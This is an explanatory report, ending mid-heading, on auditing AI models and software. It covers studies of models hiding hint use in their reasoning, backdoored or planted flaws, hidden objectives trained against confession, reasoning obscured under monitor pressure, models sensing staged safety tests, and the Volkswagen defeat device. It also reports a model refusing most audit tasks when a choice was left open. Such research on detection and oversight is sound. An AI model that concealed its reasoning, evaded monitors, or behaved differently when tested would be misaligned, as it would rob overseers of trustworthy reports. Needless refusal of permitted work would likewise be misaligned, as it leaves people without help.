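Under a one-line instruction and without a calculator, Astra declined 17 of 21 tasks that asked it to audit or repair a network, often because the request left some choice open. When a longer instruction told it to make a sensible choice and continue, it declined none of 24. A refusal to audit a network is not a finding that the network is sound.

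Liu and Yang conclude that such an audit would not require a vendor to disclose its weights. That seems right for the flaws they tested, which affected many patients and showed up in ordinary queries. Rare triggers are harder to detect, such as the one in the radiotherapy study, which affected only requests with a tumour volume in a narrow range and a missing structure. Claude found it in one of three networks by reading the weights and in a different one by sending queries.

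The calculator also returned true predictions, but a deceptive lender's calculator might not. Formally proving that a network has no incoherent pairs still requires the weights. These experiments therefore show that weights are of little use without computing power, but not that an auditor can always do without the weights.

### From planted flaws to real explanations

Researchers plant flaws so that they know the right answer, but this may make auditors look better than they are. Nusrat and Nusrat discovered an accidental flaw in the four networks in their pilot tests. When a missing structure was the only problem with a request, the networks wrongly approved 24% to 28% of such requests for automated planning. Claude found the planted flaw in all four networks but never reported the accidental one.

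The networks were also small, and most of these studies are preprints from October and November 2026. Goworek and colleagues did their work in three days, using code written mostly by the same families of language models they were testing. In the radiotherapy study, each weight takes about ten characters to print as text, so a model with a billion weights would take about ten billion characters. Auditors of large models will need code to analyse the weights, even if language models get better at reading weights directly.

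None of the studies had an auditor check a provider's explanations. The stroke study came closest, by having Astra write its own formula to explain each model. These formulas accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' predictions, compared with 95.9% for formulas fitted by an analyst. An auditor could compare such a formula with the reasons a provider gives its customers. But Astra's formulas typically had 128 terms, three times as many as the analyst's, so few customers could follow them.

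An accurate explanation of a model can also mislead readers about the world. Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean stroke models, such as two symptoms that together raised the predicted risk. Only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. The lender's letter could likewise describe the lender's model correctly even if the model has learned a pattern that is just noise.

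### Reviewing machine-learning code

Chou and colleagues cite three studies of sabotage in machine-learning work: *Auditing Sabotage Bench*, *ResearchArena* and *Ctrl-Alt-Deceit*. They conclude that auditors catch sabotaged code only modestly well and that language models often miss sabotaged models, but they give no detection or false-alarm rates.

An auditor needs both the detection rate and the false-positive rate to judge how much a review's result changes the chance of sabotage. If one codebase in 20 contains sabotage, and a reviewer catches half of these cases and wrongly flags 10% of honest codebases, a clean review would lower the chance of sabotage from 5% to about 3%. A flag would raise it to only about 21%.

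Code review can still find flaws that queries miss. In the stroke study, Liu and Yang planted each flaw by adding a few lines of code that changed a clean model's output. In an early version of their tool, a failed query displayed some of the tool's code, including the part that added the flaw. They noticed this before the first audit and hid the code so that Astra could not find the flaw by reading it. A reviewer with that code could have found even the small reversed risk factor that Astra missed in all three runs.

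The same reviewer would not have found the missing deaths in Liu and Yang's other study, because the researchers created that flaw by changing the training records, not the code.

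## Experiments on what language models say about their own reasoning

An auditor can learn even less from code about a language model's stated reasoning than about a decision model. The program that runs a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It produces the reasoning and the answer in this same way, whether or not the reasoning is faithful. Reading the weights does not show whether the reasoning is faithful either, because the same weights can produce a faithful account of one decision and a misleading account of the next. Code review can show whether another program shortens or rewrites the reasoning before customers see it, but not whether the original text was true.

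When Claude Sonnet 4 acted as a loan officer and wrote that an applicant's debts were too high, it implied that the debts led to the refusal and that the applicant's religion did not. Testing this causal claim requires changing the debts, the religion or the reasoning itself and checking whether the decision changes.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four requirements for faithful reasoning. The steps must matter to the answer, the answer must really come from the steps, the text must disclose every important cause, and the reasoning must meet proper standards, such as those of logic. The last requirement is doubtful, since a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. Barez and colleagues say this requirement is not strict. Most experiments test only one of the four, so the same reasoning can pass one test and fail another.

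### The hint test

In the most common experiment, researchers plant a cause for a model's answer and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, then ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, they treat the hint as the cause, and a judge, usually another language model, checks whether the reasoning mentions it. They exclude all other cases, because the reasoning need not mention a hint that didn't change the answer.

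Suppose researchers ask a model 1,000 questions, it switches to the hinted answer on 200 of them, and its reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of those. The acknowledgement rate is 50/200, or 25%. In the remaining 150 cases, the hint changed the answer but the reasoning didn't mention the hint, so the reasoning was misleading on 15% of all the questions.

Some of the 200 switches may have happened by chance, since a language model can give different answers to the same question. If 20 of them would have happened without the hint, and the reasoning in those 20 never mentioned it, then the reasoning mentioned the hint in 50 of the 180 switches it caused, or 28%. Researchers can reduce the number of chance switches by making the model always pick the most probable token.

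Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team rearranged the options in a prompt so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. When the bias favored a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed justifications for it, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks.

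Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought before answering. Anthropic tested two of them in 2025, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, led a model to exploit hints more often, the model mentioned them in its reasoning in less than 2% of cases.

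Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions. Excluding a hint that only reordered the options, the hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently better. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge every case. Young also judged the cases with a keyword search and, when the search found nothing, a vote of three other language models.

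| What the hint told the model | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags on the question list this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
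| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The judges' results differed most on the professor's opinion. The keyword search accepted any mention of the opinion, whereas Claude had to decide whether the reasoning relied on it. If a model mentions the opinion, says it is setting it aside and then reaches the same answer as the professor, its reasoning passes the keyword search but may fail Claude's stricter check.

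The choice of hints and judges can change the result as much as the choice of model does. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed its use of hints 39% of the time in Anthropic's study, 74.8% in Young's, and 59% in a study by Chua and Evans that Barez and colleagues cite. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, and the model may have been updated in between. An auditor therefore can't use these rates to estimate how often a model would disclose that it had used an applicant's religion.

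An auditor who sees only the final answer misses most of a model's references to the hints that changed its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had changed. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning contained words referring to the hint but the final answer did not. Both did in 32.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. Young interprets a similar gap as systematic suppression, but the prompt asked for exactly one option, and a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out nearly all of the reasoning. Whatever explains the gap, a provider that shows customers only the final answer withholds the text that more often mentions the hint.

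### Hints in emails and files

Language models increasingly work as agents that fetch emails, files and web pages, so something other than the user's question may bias their answers. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 models questions with two sides, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each prompt contained evidence of the user's leanings, either in the user's message or in data returned by a tool. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the leaning.

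They required the reasoning to record a decision to tailor the answer to the user, a stricter standard than a mere mention. All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when the evidence came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, with gaps from 8 to 77 percentage points. They also did so less often when they had to infer the user's leaning. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between the user's message and the tool by at most 7 points.

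Coincidence may explain part of this gap. Between 43% and 58% of the answers matched the user's leaning, and with only two sides to choose from, some would match by chance. In those cases the model had nothing to disclose. If models are influenced less by data from tools, coincidences would make up a larger share of the matches there and lower the disclosure rate. Gema and colleagues excluded cases where the model had taken a firm position without the evidence, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

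### What a missing mention proves

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A language model performs a huge number of calculations in parallel, so a few paragraphs of text must leave most of them out. Zaman and Srivastava ran the hint test on three small models, and it marked at least 80% of the cases as unfaithful. They then ran other tests on the cases that failed.

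In one test, researchers replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to the original answer. In many settings, the answer changed in more than 20% of the failed cases, and the share reached as high as 60%. In another test, they altered the model's weights to make it unlearn one reasoning step at a time, then checked whether its answer changed. For one of the models, at least half of the cases they could test contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

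They also sampled 128 responses to each question and asked how likely it was that at least one of k responses would mention the hint. If n responses switched to the hinted answer and c of those mentioned the hint, the probability is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With 16 responses per question, one model came close to 90% for the professor hint. Zaman and Srivastava take this rise as a sign that the reasoning was incomplete rather than unfaithful. But the formula gives about 90% even if only 16 of 128 responses mention the hint. A customer receives one response, and in this example it would omit the hint seven times out of eight. For hints hidden in tags or marked with black squares, extra responses hardly helped.

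Their strongest point is that a hint can work through reasoning that never mentions it. A sentence about religion might lead a model to focus on an applicant's debts, and the paragraph about debts might then produce the refusal. Each written step would have contributed to the decision. That matters to someone studying how the model works, but the applicant would still not learn that the same debts would have been acceptable with a different religion.

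### Tests that change the reasoning

Other experiments test whether the written steps affect the answer. Suppose a model finds the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12 cm. It calculates the third side as 13 cm and adds all three to get 30 cm. An experimenter changes the 13 to 16 and lets the model continue from there. If it answers 33, it is using the written step, but if it still answers 30, it got the number some other way. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors like this. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or removed steps to see whether the model needed them.

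Researchers can also insert errors at several points to see which steps have the most influence. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) makes up to five altered copies of each chain of thought, each with an error in a different place and everything after the error deleted. It includes only questions the model had answered correctly, so that the results don't mix unfaithful reasoning with failure at the task. This restriction makes the results less relevant to disputed decisions, which may well be wrong.

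These tests can underestimate how much a step matters. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that gives 12 as the square root of 144, and still does so after an experimenter deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12", perhaps because it has also memorised the result. When researchers block one route to an answer, the model can use another, so the deletion doesn't reveal which one it originally used.

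The tests can also overestimate how much the written reasoning affects the answer. An edited chain of thought may be unlike anything the model would write, and the answer may change because the text is so unusual. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) compared text edits with changes to activations, the numbers that a network's layers compute. About three quarters of the steps affected the answer under a strict version of the activation test. The text edits gave a higher figure in every condition, and the difference was greatest on the easiest questions. The experiment used small models from one family on artificial lookup tasks, so the three-quarters figure may not apply to ordinary reasoning.

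None of these edits can reveal a cause that the reasoning leaves out. To find such a cause, an auditor has to change the input. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this kind of search. One language model looks through another's responses for unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B said in 26 of 30 responses that the function randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns numbers from 2 to 11. After the investigating model renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, which showed that the original names had misled it.

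An investigation costs about $1 to $2 and needs only black-box access. It works like a search for incoherent pairs, except that the auditor compares rates over many responses instead of two fixed decisions. Both methods can find only causes that a person or program selects to change.

### Auditing games with a hidden objective

Researchers have also tested whether auditors can find what a model conceals about itself. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and others try to discover it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model trained to exploit flaws in how its training scored it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues write that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model did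 not.

This is weak evidence that access to a model's weights helps auditors. Training data can reveal an objective directly, because it contains the texts the model learned it from. Comparing a team that had both weights and training data with a team that had neither cannot separate their effects, and four teams are too few to show how often either kind of access leads to success.

Marks and colleagues also used two techniques that need neither weights nor data. In one, the auditor has the model continue plain text instead of answering as an assistant. In the other, the model writes the user's next message. A model that has learned to withhold information in its assistant replies may reveal it in other kinds of text. The auditor needs control over the exact text the model receives, which a provider's public service may not offer.

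AuditBench turns the game into a test that researchers can repeat. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour through either documents describing it or sample conversations, and added weaker or stronger training against confessing. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then acted as the auditor 16 times per version with each set of tools.

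| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied samples of the model writing as the user | 53.2% |
| Many varied replies whose first words were fixed in advance | 51.6% |
| Conversations collected by another automated tester | 30.9% |
| Changes to activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

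The three best tools do not need activations. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had weaker training against confessing. They lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing. The honesty tool often made models confess to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted effort on these.

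The results also suggest that much of the auditor's success depended on traces of the training data. Having the model continue plain text worked best on models trained on documents, finding up to 86.6% of the behaviours. These models had probably learned to reproduce such documents, so the auditor was recovering part of the training data through the model. For models trained on sample conversations and more strongly trained against confessing, the average success rate fell to 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

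Even these figures overstate the auditor's performance, because it could make ten guesses about each model and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. Every model also had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often an auditor would report one in a model that has none.

### Reading activations

A model's activations can reveal reasoning that its text does not. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote an incorrect but otherwise ordinary-looking calculation that arrived at 4. Its activations showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

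Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens that turns activations into lists of words. Let h be the activation at one layer and one position in the text. A small change in h alters the activations in the last layer, at that position and later ones. The researchers measured this effect over 1,000 prompts and averaged it into a matrix J for each layer. They then calculated

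scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h)),

where W is the model's own table for turning final activations into words, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns them into probabilities. The words with the highest scores are those that the activation generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, even if it never writes them in this conversation.

The lens produced the words "reward" and "bias" for a model that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of its scoring system, and "secretly" and "trick" for one trained to write malicious code. The researchers already knew how each model had been trained, whereas an auditor with an unfamiliar model would see many words and have to decide which mattered.

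A word can also appear on the list without its concept having affected the answer. To check, researchers change the activation and see how the model's output changes. They can swap the strengths of two concepts, leaving everything else the same, or remove one concept entirely. Gurnee and colleagues found that activations sometimes contained words such as "fake" and "fictional" during safety tests, as if the model were treating the situation as staged. Removing those concepts could make the model behave maliciously when it had not done so before. If the lens produced the name of a religion while a model was writing about an applicant's debts, an auditor could remove that concept and see whether the loan decision changed.

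Gurnee and colleagues call the lens imperfect. Its basic form detects only concepts that a single token can express, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Using it also requires access to the model's weights.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) covers two other tools, which describe activations in whole sentences. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder consists of two language models. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilt version close to the original.

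That reward doesn't require every statement in the description to be true. According to *From Correlation to Cause*, the descriptions contain false claims about the text the model was reading, and further training does not make these less frequent. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, finds that standard training makes the descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds unsupported details. These details increased more slowly with Chen's alternative training method, which considers the full range of activations that could fit a description.

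*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used 40 conversations to test whether the reconstruction score can distinguish true descriptions of an activation from false ones. The true description scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was a fluent description of the same activation with one, two or four false claims, the true description scored higher only 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On this evidence, the score would hardly help an auditor who suspects a model of deception and needs to know whether a particular claim is true.

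Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such tools help explain ordinary behaviour. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change another model's response. Sometimes it saw only the conversation, and sometimes it could also use activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into labelled features. None of the three improved its predictions. The natural-language autoencoder's sentences usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had a real effect.

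All three tools had helped in earlier auditing games, but those games may have been too easy, because behaviour planted by narrow training may leave clearer traces than behaviour a model acquires normally. The probes that Goyal and colleagues trained to recognise lies had a related problem with unfamiliar kinds of lie. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictor change activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Their result is therefore evidence against reading activations, but not against tests in which researchers remove a concept and observe what happens.

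### Using reasoning that is not fully faithful

Barez and colleagues argue that nobody should treat stated reasoning as an explanation without further checks. They collected 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought and had a language model classify how each paper used them. In 217 papers, a central claim depended on the reasoning being faithful. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers. Barez and colleagues still support using the reasoning to communicate with people and to monitor models for misbehaviour.

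Monitoring a model's reasoning for sabotage demands less than explaining its behavior, because the reasoning only has to contain some sign of sabotage, not a complete list of causes. Some researchers also argue that models can't do difficult tasks without writing down intermediate steps, so a plan complicated enough to be dangerous would probably show up in the text. Barez and colleagues cite a study by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which AI agents' reasoning revealed that they were cheating on their tasks.

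This advantage varies with the model and the situation. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna look for answers tailored to the user's leanings. Seeing the reasoning helped it when the evidence was in the user's message, but had no detectable benefit when the evidence came from a tool.

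Mentioning a factor in the reasoning is much stronger evidence that it influenced the decision than omitting it is evidence that it didn't. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that religion influenced a loan decision, and the model's reasoning doesn't mention religion. If the reasoning mentions such influences 25% of the time, and never mentions religion when it played no part, the chance falls only to 43%. If it mentions them 90% of the time, the chance falls to 9%. The auditor rarely knows the right rate, because published rates come from experiments that planted hints in exam questions. If the reasoning mentions religion, the auditor can test whether it influenced the decision by changing only that detail.

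Some researchers consider faithfulness too strict a standard, because people also give reasons that did not drive their decisions. A doctor can check a model's diagnosis against textbook reasoning even if the model reached it by recalling similar cases. Barez and colleagues reply that investigators can check people's accounts against documents and other evidence, while users often accept a model's account unchecked. The reply is fair, but an auditor can question a model more thoroughly than they could question a person, by repeating a case many times with one detail changed. The doctor's example also concerns whether a conclusion is correct, while an applicant who asks why the lender refused her wants to know what actually led to the refusal.

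Training can make the reasoning less informative. When Baker and colleagues included a monitor's verdict on the reasoning in the training reward, models learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing to misbehave. An auditor should therefore check the training code and its settings to see whether the provider rewarded or penalised the content of the model's reasoning, though this check can't show whether any particular chain of thought is true.

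## Cases in which outsiders examined deployed systems

Outsiders have read the code of several systems in everyday use, including car engines, DNA software, breath-test machines and voting machines. Programmers wrote the rules of all these systems by hand, which makes the systems easier to review than a trained model. Outsiders have seldom had access to the code behind the explanations that Facebook and TikTok give users, so they have tested those explanations without it.

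### Volkswagen's engine software

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests. Regulators test a car on rollers while it follows a published schedule of speeds. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected this schedule and kept emissions low during the test, but on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. *How They Did It*, a 2017 paper by Contag, Li and colleagues, explained how the software worked.

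The team consisted of researchers from two universities and one independent researcher. They got many of the compiled programs from Volkswagen's website for repair shops and others from car enthusiasts who modify engines for more power. Bosch, which made the engine computer and wrote its software, did not supply the material. The enthusiasts also trade Bosch's function sheets, diagrams of what each part of the software does. One set ran to 8,771 pages. The researchers needed the sheets to navigate the compiled programs, which consist of machine instructions with no comments. They also checked that key parts of the sheets matched the machine code, in case somebody had altered the documents.

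One diagram calculates what Bosch called the "customer-specific acoustic condition". The customer was Volkswagen, and the condition had the effect of telling the car whether it might be undergoing a test. It switched on when the engine started within limits of temperature and air pressure that ordinary journeys easily meet. The software then looked for evidence that no test was taking place. It measured the time t since the car first exceeded a certain speed and the distance d it had travelled, and checked whether

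lower(t) ≤ d ≤ upper(t)

for several pairs of curves. Many of the pairs closely followed an official test. The US urban test, for example, averages 34 km/h, so a car at that speed covers about 3 km in five minutes. A car on a motorway at 120 km/h covers 10 km and leaves the range for that test. Once a car had left every range at least once, the software ruled out a test and switched to other engine settings.

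The curves first appear in a version of the device from May 2007, and later versions had seven pairs and then ten. For three of the ten, the software also checked the steering wheel. If the driver turned it more than 20 degrees for about a second, the software ruled out those tests, presumably because a car on rollers doesn't need to be steered.

Contag and colleagues wrote a program called CurveDiff to search for these comparisons automatically. It flagged a potential defeat device in 406 of 926 pieces of engine software covering eight years. CurveDiff was built to find Volkswagen's design, so the other 520 may contain defeat devices of a different design. The team found one such device in the Fiat 500X, which cut back its emission controls 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, when many emissions tests are already over.

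This code is unusually good evidence of intent, because there is no obvious acoustic reason to compare a journey with the US government's test schedule. But the researchers had a large advantage, because Volkswagen had already admitted cheating and they knew roughly what to look for. Bosch's documents also described the mechanism accurately, apart from its name, so an auditor who only checked the code against them would have found nothing wrong. The code conflicted with the law, which prohibits software that weakens emission controls in normal driving, with a few exceptions.

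In a news release from UC San Diego, Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, said that laboratory emissions tests are no longer enough. Measurements can still expose a defeat device if the car can't tell it is being measured, just as verification queries can expose a lender that can't recognise them. Investigators in Europe were already looking into Fiat's parent company because its cars emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory.

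### New York's DNA software

In 2010, New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner began using the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), a program it had developed to analyse DNA samples that may contain material from several people. For more than five years, defence lawyers asked for an expert to review the code and were refused, even when they offered to keep the code secret. Meanwhile, the laboratory used the program in over 1,300 criminal cases.

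Nathan Adams, a defence expert in a federal case, carried out the first outside review in 2016. *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System* recounts that he found a function the laboratory had never disclosed, which could drop some of the DNA data from the calculation, including data that might have helped the defence. By reading the code, Adams could see that the laboratory's description of its method left out this step. Black-box tests might have produced slightly odd results without revealing the cause.

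Finding the function did not show how much it affected results, which *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) measured on 439 samples. The function dropped data in 104 of them (23.7%). It tended to make a person's DNA look more likely to be in a sample when it was not. This bias is serious in a criminal case, but the program did not necessarily give the wrong answer in all 104 samples, because the remaining data may have pointed the same way in many of them. The figures also don't show why the laboratory added the function or failed to disclose it.

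A court order at first kept the code secret. Judge Valerie Caproni lifted the order after a request from the news organisation ProPublica, which then published the code, as SOFREP's *Federal judge unseals New York crime lab's software for analyzing DNA evidence* reports. People other than the original expert could then check his findings.

Heimdahl and Matthews (2020) argue that flaws in forensic software often stay hidden until a court has someone review the code. They were not neutral, since they were working for a defendant who wanted access to another DNA program, TrueAllele. Still, the history of FST supports their claim. Lawyers in hundreds of trials had reason to look for faults in it, but none found this function without the code.

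### New Jersey's breath tests

The New Jersey courts left a much fuller record of what a code review found and missed. Twenty people charged with drunk driving challenged the Alcotest 7110, a breath-test machine made by Draeger. The machine measures the alcohol in each breath twice, once with infrared light and once with a fuel cell, which produces an electrical signal when it reacts with alcohol. A normal test uses two breaths, so it gives four readings.

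Draeger at first refused to show its code, so the retired judge appointed to examine the evidence had to rely on black-box tests with samples of known alcohol content. After hearing four months of testimony, he found the machine reliable in February 2007. In its final ruling in the case, *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court found considerable merit in this approach, because a machine that consistently measures known samples correctly may not need further explanation. But the defendants could be convicted on the machine's reading alone, and when Draeger joined the case, the court gave them a chance to have the code examined.

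An earlier order by the New Jersey Supreme Court in *State v. Chun* (2007) set out the terms. An independent software company would read the code at the defendants' expense and report within 90 days of receiving it. Draeger could object to the defendants' choice of company. The review could address only whether the software reliably analysed, recorded and reported breath tests. Base One, working for the defendants, and SysTest eventually examined the code.

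The review led to the discovery of one error that could produce a wrong result. If the readings from the first two breaths were too far apart, the machine required a third breath, making six readings. The programmer had reserved space for only four in one part of the calculation, which altered the second fuel-cell reading. The machine was supposed to report the lowest acceptable reading, cut to two decimal places. If the altered reading should have been the lowest, the driver got a higher result than the correct one. Draeger's own expert identified the error, and Draeger's programmer, Brian Shaffer, admitted causing it. Since the printed report still showed all six readings correctly, the court ordered the state to recalculate the affected results.

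Both companies missed a software adjustment that Shaffer disclosed near the end of his testimony. Fuel cells give lower readings as they age, so the software sometimes raised the fuel-cell reading by up to a quarter of its gap from the infrared reading. If the infrared reading was 0.100 and the fuel-cell reading 0.092, for example, the software could add up to 0.002. Draeger had promoted the machine as making two independent measurements, but this adjustment made the fuel-cell measurement depend partly on the infrared one.

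The late discovery did not worry the court. The machine had measured known samples accurately, and the fuel-cell reading was sometimes higher than the infrared one, which would be unlikely if hidden code were always raising it to match. This is a fair argument that the results were accurate, but it does not make Draeger's claim about how the machine reached them true. An auditor of explanations would care about that claim, and two companies with the complete code had failed to notice that it was false.

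Other findings were disputed because the code did not show whether something was a mistake. The software averaged the first two infrared measurements, then averaged the result with the third, and so on, so the last measurement always counted for half. For measurements of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, this method gives 0.085 instead of 0.08. Schneier, in *Software Problems with a Breath Alcohol Detector*, repeats the defence's criticism that this is not a correct average. The court accepted Draeger's explanation that later air comes from deeper in the lungs and better reflects the alcohol in the blood. The same code would be a mistake in a program meant to calculate an ordinary average.

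The two sides also disagreed about the general quality of the code. A defence summary, *Summary of the Software House Findings for the Source Code*, reports 19,400 potential errors. The state and Draeger said that most of these were matters of style, and the court found that only the lost reading could produce a wrong report. But it directed the state to have the software corrected to restore a disabled safety feature that shut the machine down after a serious fault. According to the same summary, SysTest found no sign that the software was meant to misdirect results.

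One of the most important problems came to light without the code review. Earlier rulings required two breath tests to agree within 0.01. After a lower court misdescribed this rule, the state had Draeger reprogram the machine to accept a range twice as wide. In the Supreme Court's example, the infrared readings are 0.089 and 0.091 and the fuel-cell readings are 0.080 and 0.084. The average is 0.086, so every reading should lie between 0.081 and 0.091, and 0.080 fails. With that average, the reprogrammed machine accepted anything from 0.076 to 0.096 and did not prompt for a third test. A state official admitted the change in testimony, and data from two counties showed that third tests had become much rarer. The court ruled that results outside the correct range could not be used as proof that a driver was over the limit.

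### Later disputes over breath tests

A review of Draeger's next model, the Alcotest 9510, failed before it produced any findings. In May 2023, New Jersey's Supreme Court appointed a judge to examine whether the machine was reliable and paused some drunk-driving cases that depended on it. The parties then spent more than two years disputing who should pay for the defence's experts. Colleen Cunningham, the defendant in the test case, did not qualify for public funding, and the court repeatedly refused to make the state pay. She withdrew her challenge. In December 2025, the court dismissed the case and allowed the paused prosecutions to continue, according to New Jersey Courts' *Supreme Court Lifts Limited Stay of DWI Matters* (2025). It had not decided whether the machine was reliable. Other defendants can still challenge it, but each would face the same costs.

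In Washington State, the 9510 had two conflicting specifications. State rules required rounding the average of the readings before calculating how far apart they could be. The machine instead truncated the average, dropping the extra digits. According to the Kitsap County District Court's *Dräger Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, the state toxicologist's purchasing requirements had called for truncation. A reviewer would therefore have reported a fault after comparing the code with the regulations, but would have approved it after comparing it with the purchasing requirements. The difference is less than one unit in the last digit kept, so it would seldom change a result. The district court nevertheless excluded the machine's results from all its drunk-driving cases. The dispute went to the state's supreme court, whose judges were divided, according to Justia's *State v. Keller*.

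### California's voting machines

In 2007, California's secretary of state commissioned teams led by the University of California to examine voting systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. The teams had the source code, documentation and machines for several weeks that summer, and they reported serious security weaknesses in all three systems. The state withdrew its approval and then restored it with conditions, such as tighter security. Manufacturers objected that real attackers would not have the code or unlimited access to the machines.

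That objection matters for judging how likely an attack is, but less for auditing the provider, which has the code and complete access to its own system. However, these reviewers were looking mainly for ways outsiders could tamper with an election. They were not testing whether a manufacturer had hidden something, so their success doesn't show how well they would have detected that.

The *InkaVote Plus Source Code Review* (2007), a separate review later that year, covered the system used in Los Angeles. It explains that the system's polling-place machine could count ballots and print results, but that the city and county used it only for audio ballots and for checking voters' ballots for errors. A central system counted the votes. An error in the machine's counting code would therefore not have changed the result there, and a reviewer could not have learned this from the code.

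### From written rules to trained models

Reviewers traced the lost breath-test reading to code that reserved four places for six numbers, and New York's missing DNA data to a single function that removed it. In both cases, the problem came from a short passage of code whose effect a reader could work out. Reviewers also had something to compare the code with, such as a description of the DNA method or the legal definition of a defeat device.

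The Volkswagen case comes closest to a trained model because the software's behaviour depended partly on numbers stored separately from the code. Bosch built the software, and car manufacturers adjusted it by changing these numbers, which also made up the curves used to recognise emissions tests. As with the lender's three-line program, someone who had read the code but not the numbers could not have known which tests the software recognised.

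Contag and colleagues could interpret the numbers because Bosch had labelled the numbers with names and units and marked their place in a diagram. When the researchers plotted the curves, some matched published emissions tests. Training doesn't label a network's weights this way. If the lender's network learned to recognise an auditor's queries, the ability might be spread over thousands of weights that also affect ordinary decisions, so there might be no single set of numbers to plot.

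A lender also uses ordinary code around its network to prepare the applicant's data, round the score, apply the threshold and turn the result into a letter. Reviewers can examine this code much as they examined the Alcotest. They should also question the programmers, since only Shaffer's testimony revealed the fuel-cell adjustment. To audit the network itself, they need a definite requirement to test or prove, such as the absence of incoherent pairs, because a goal like "make good lending decisions" is too vague to check against a set of weights.

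### Checking Facebook's and TikTok's explanations

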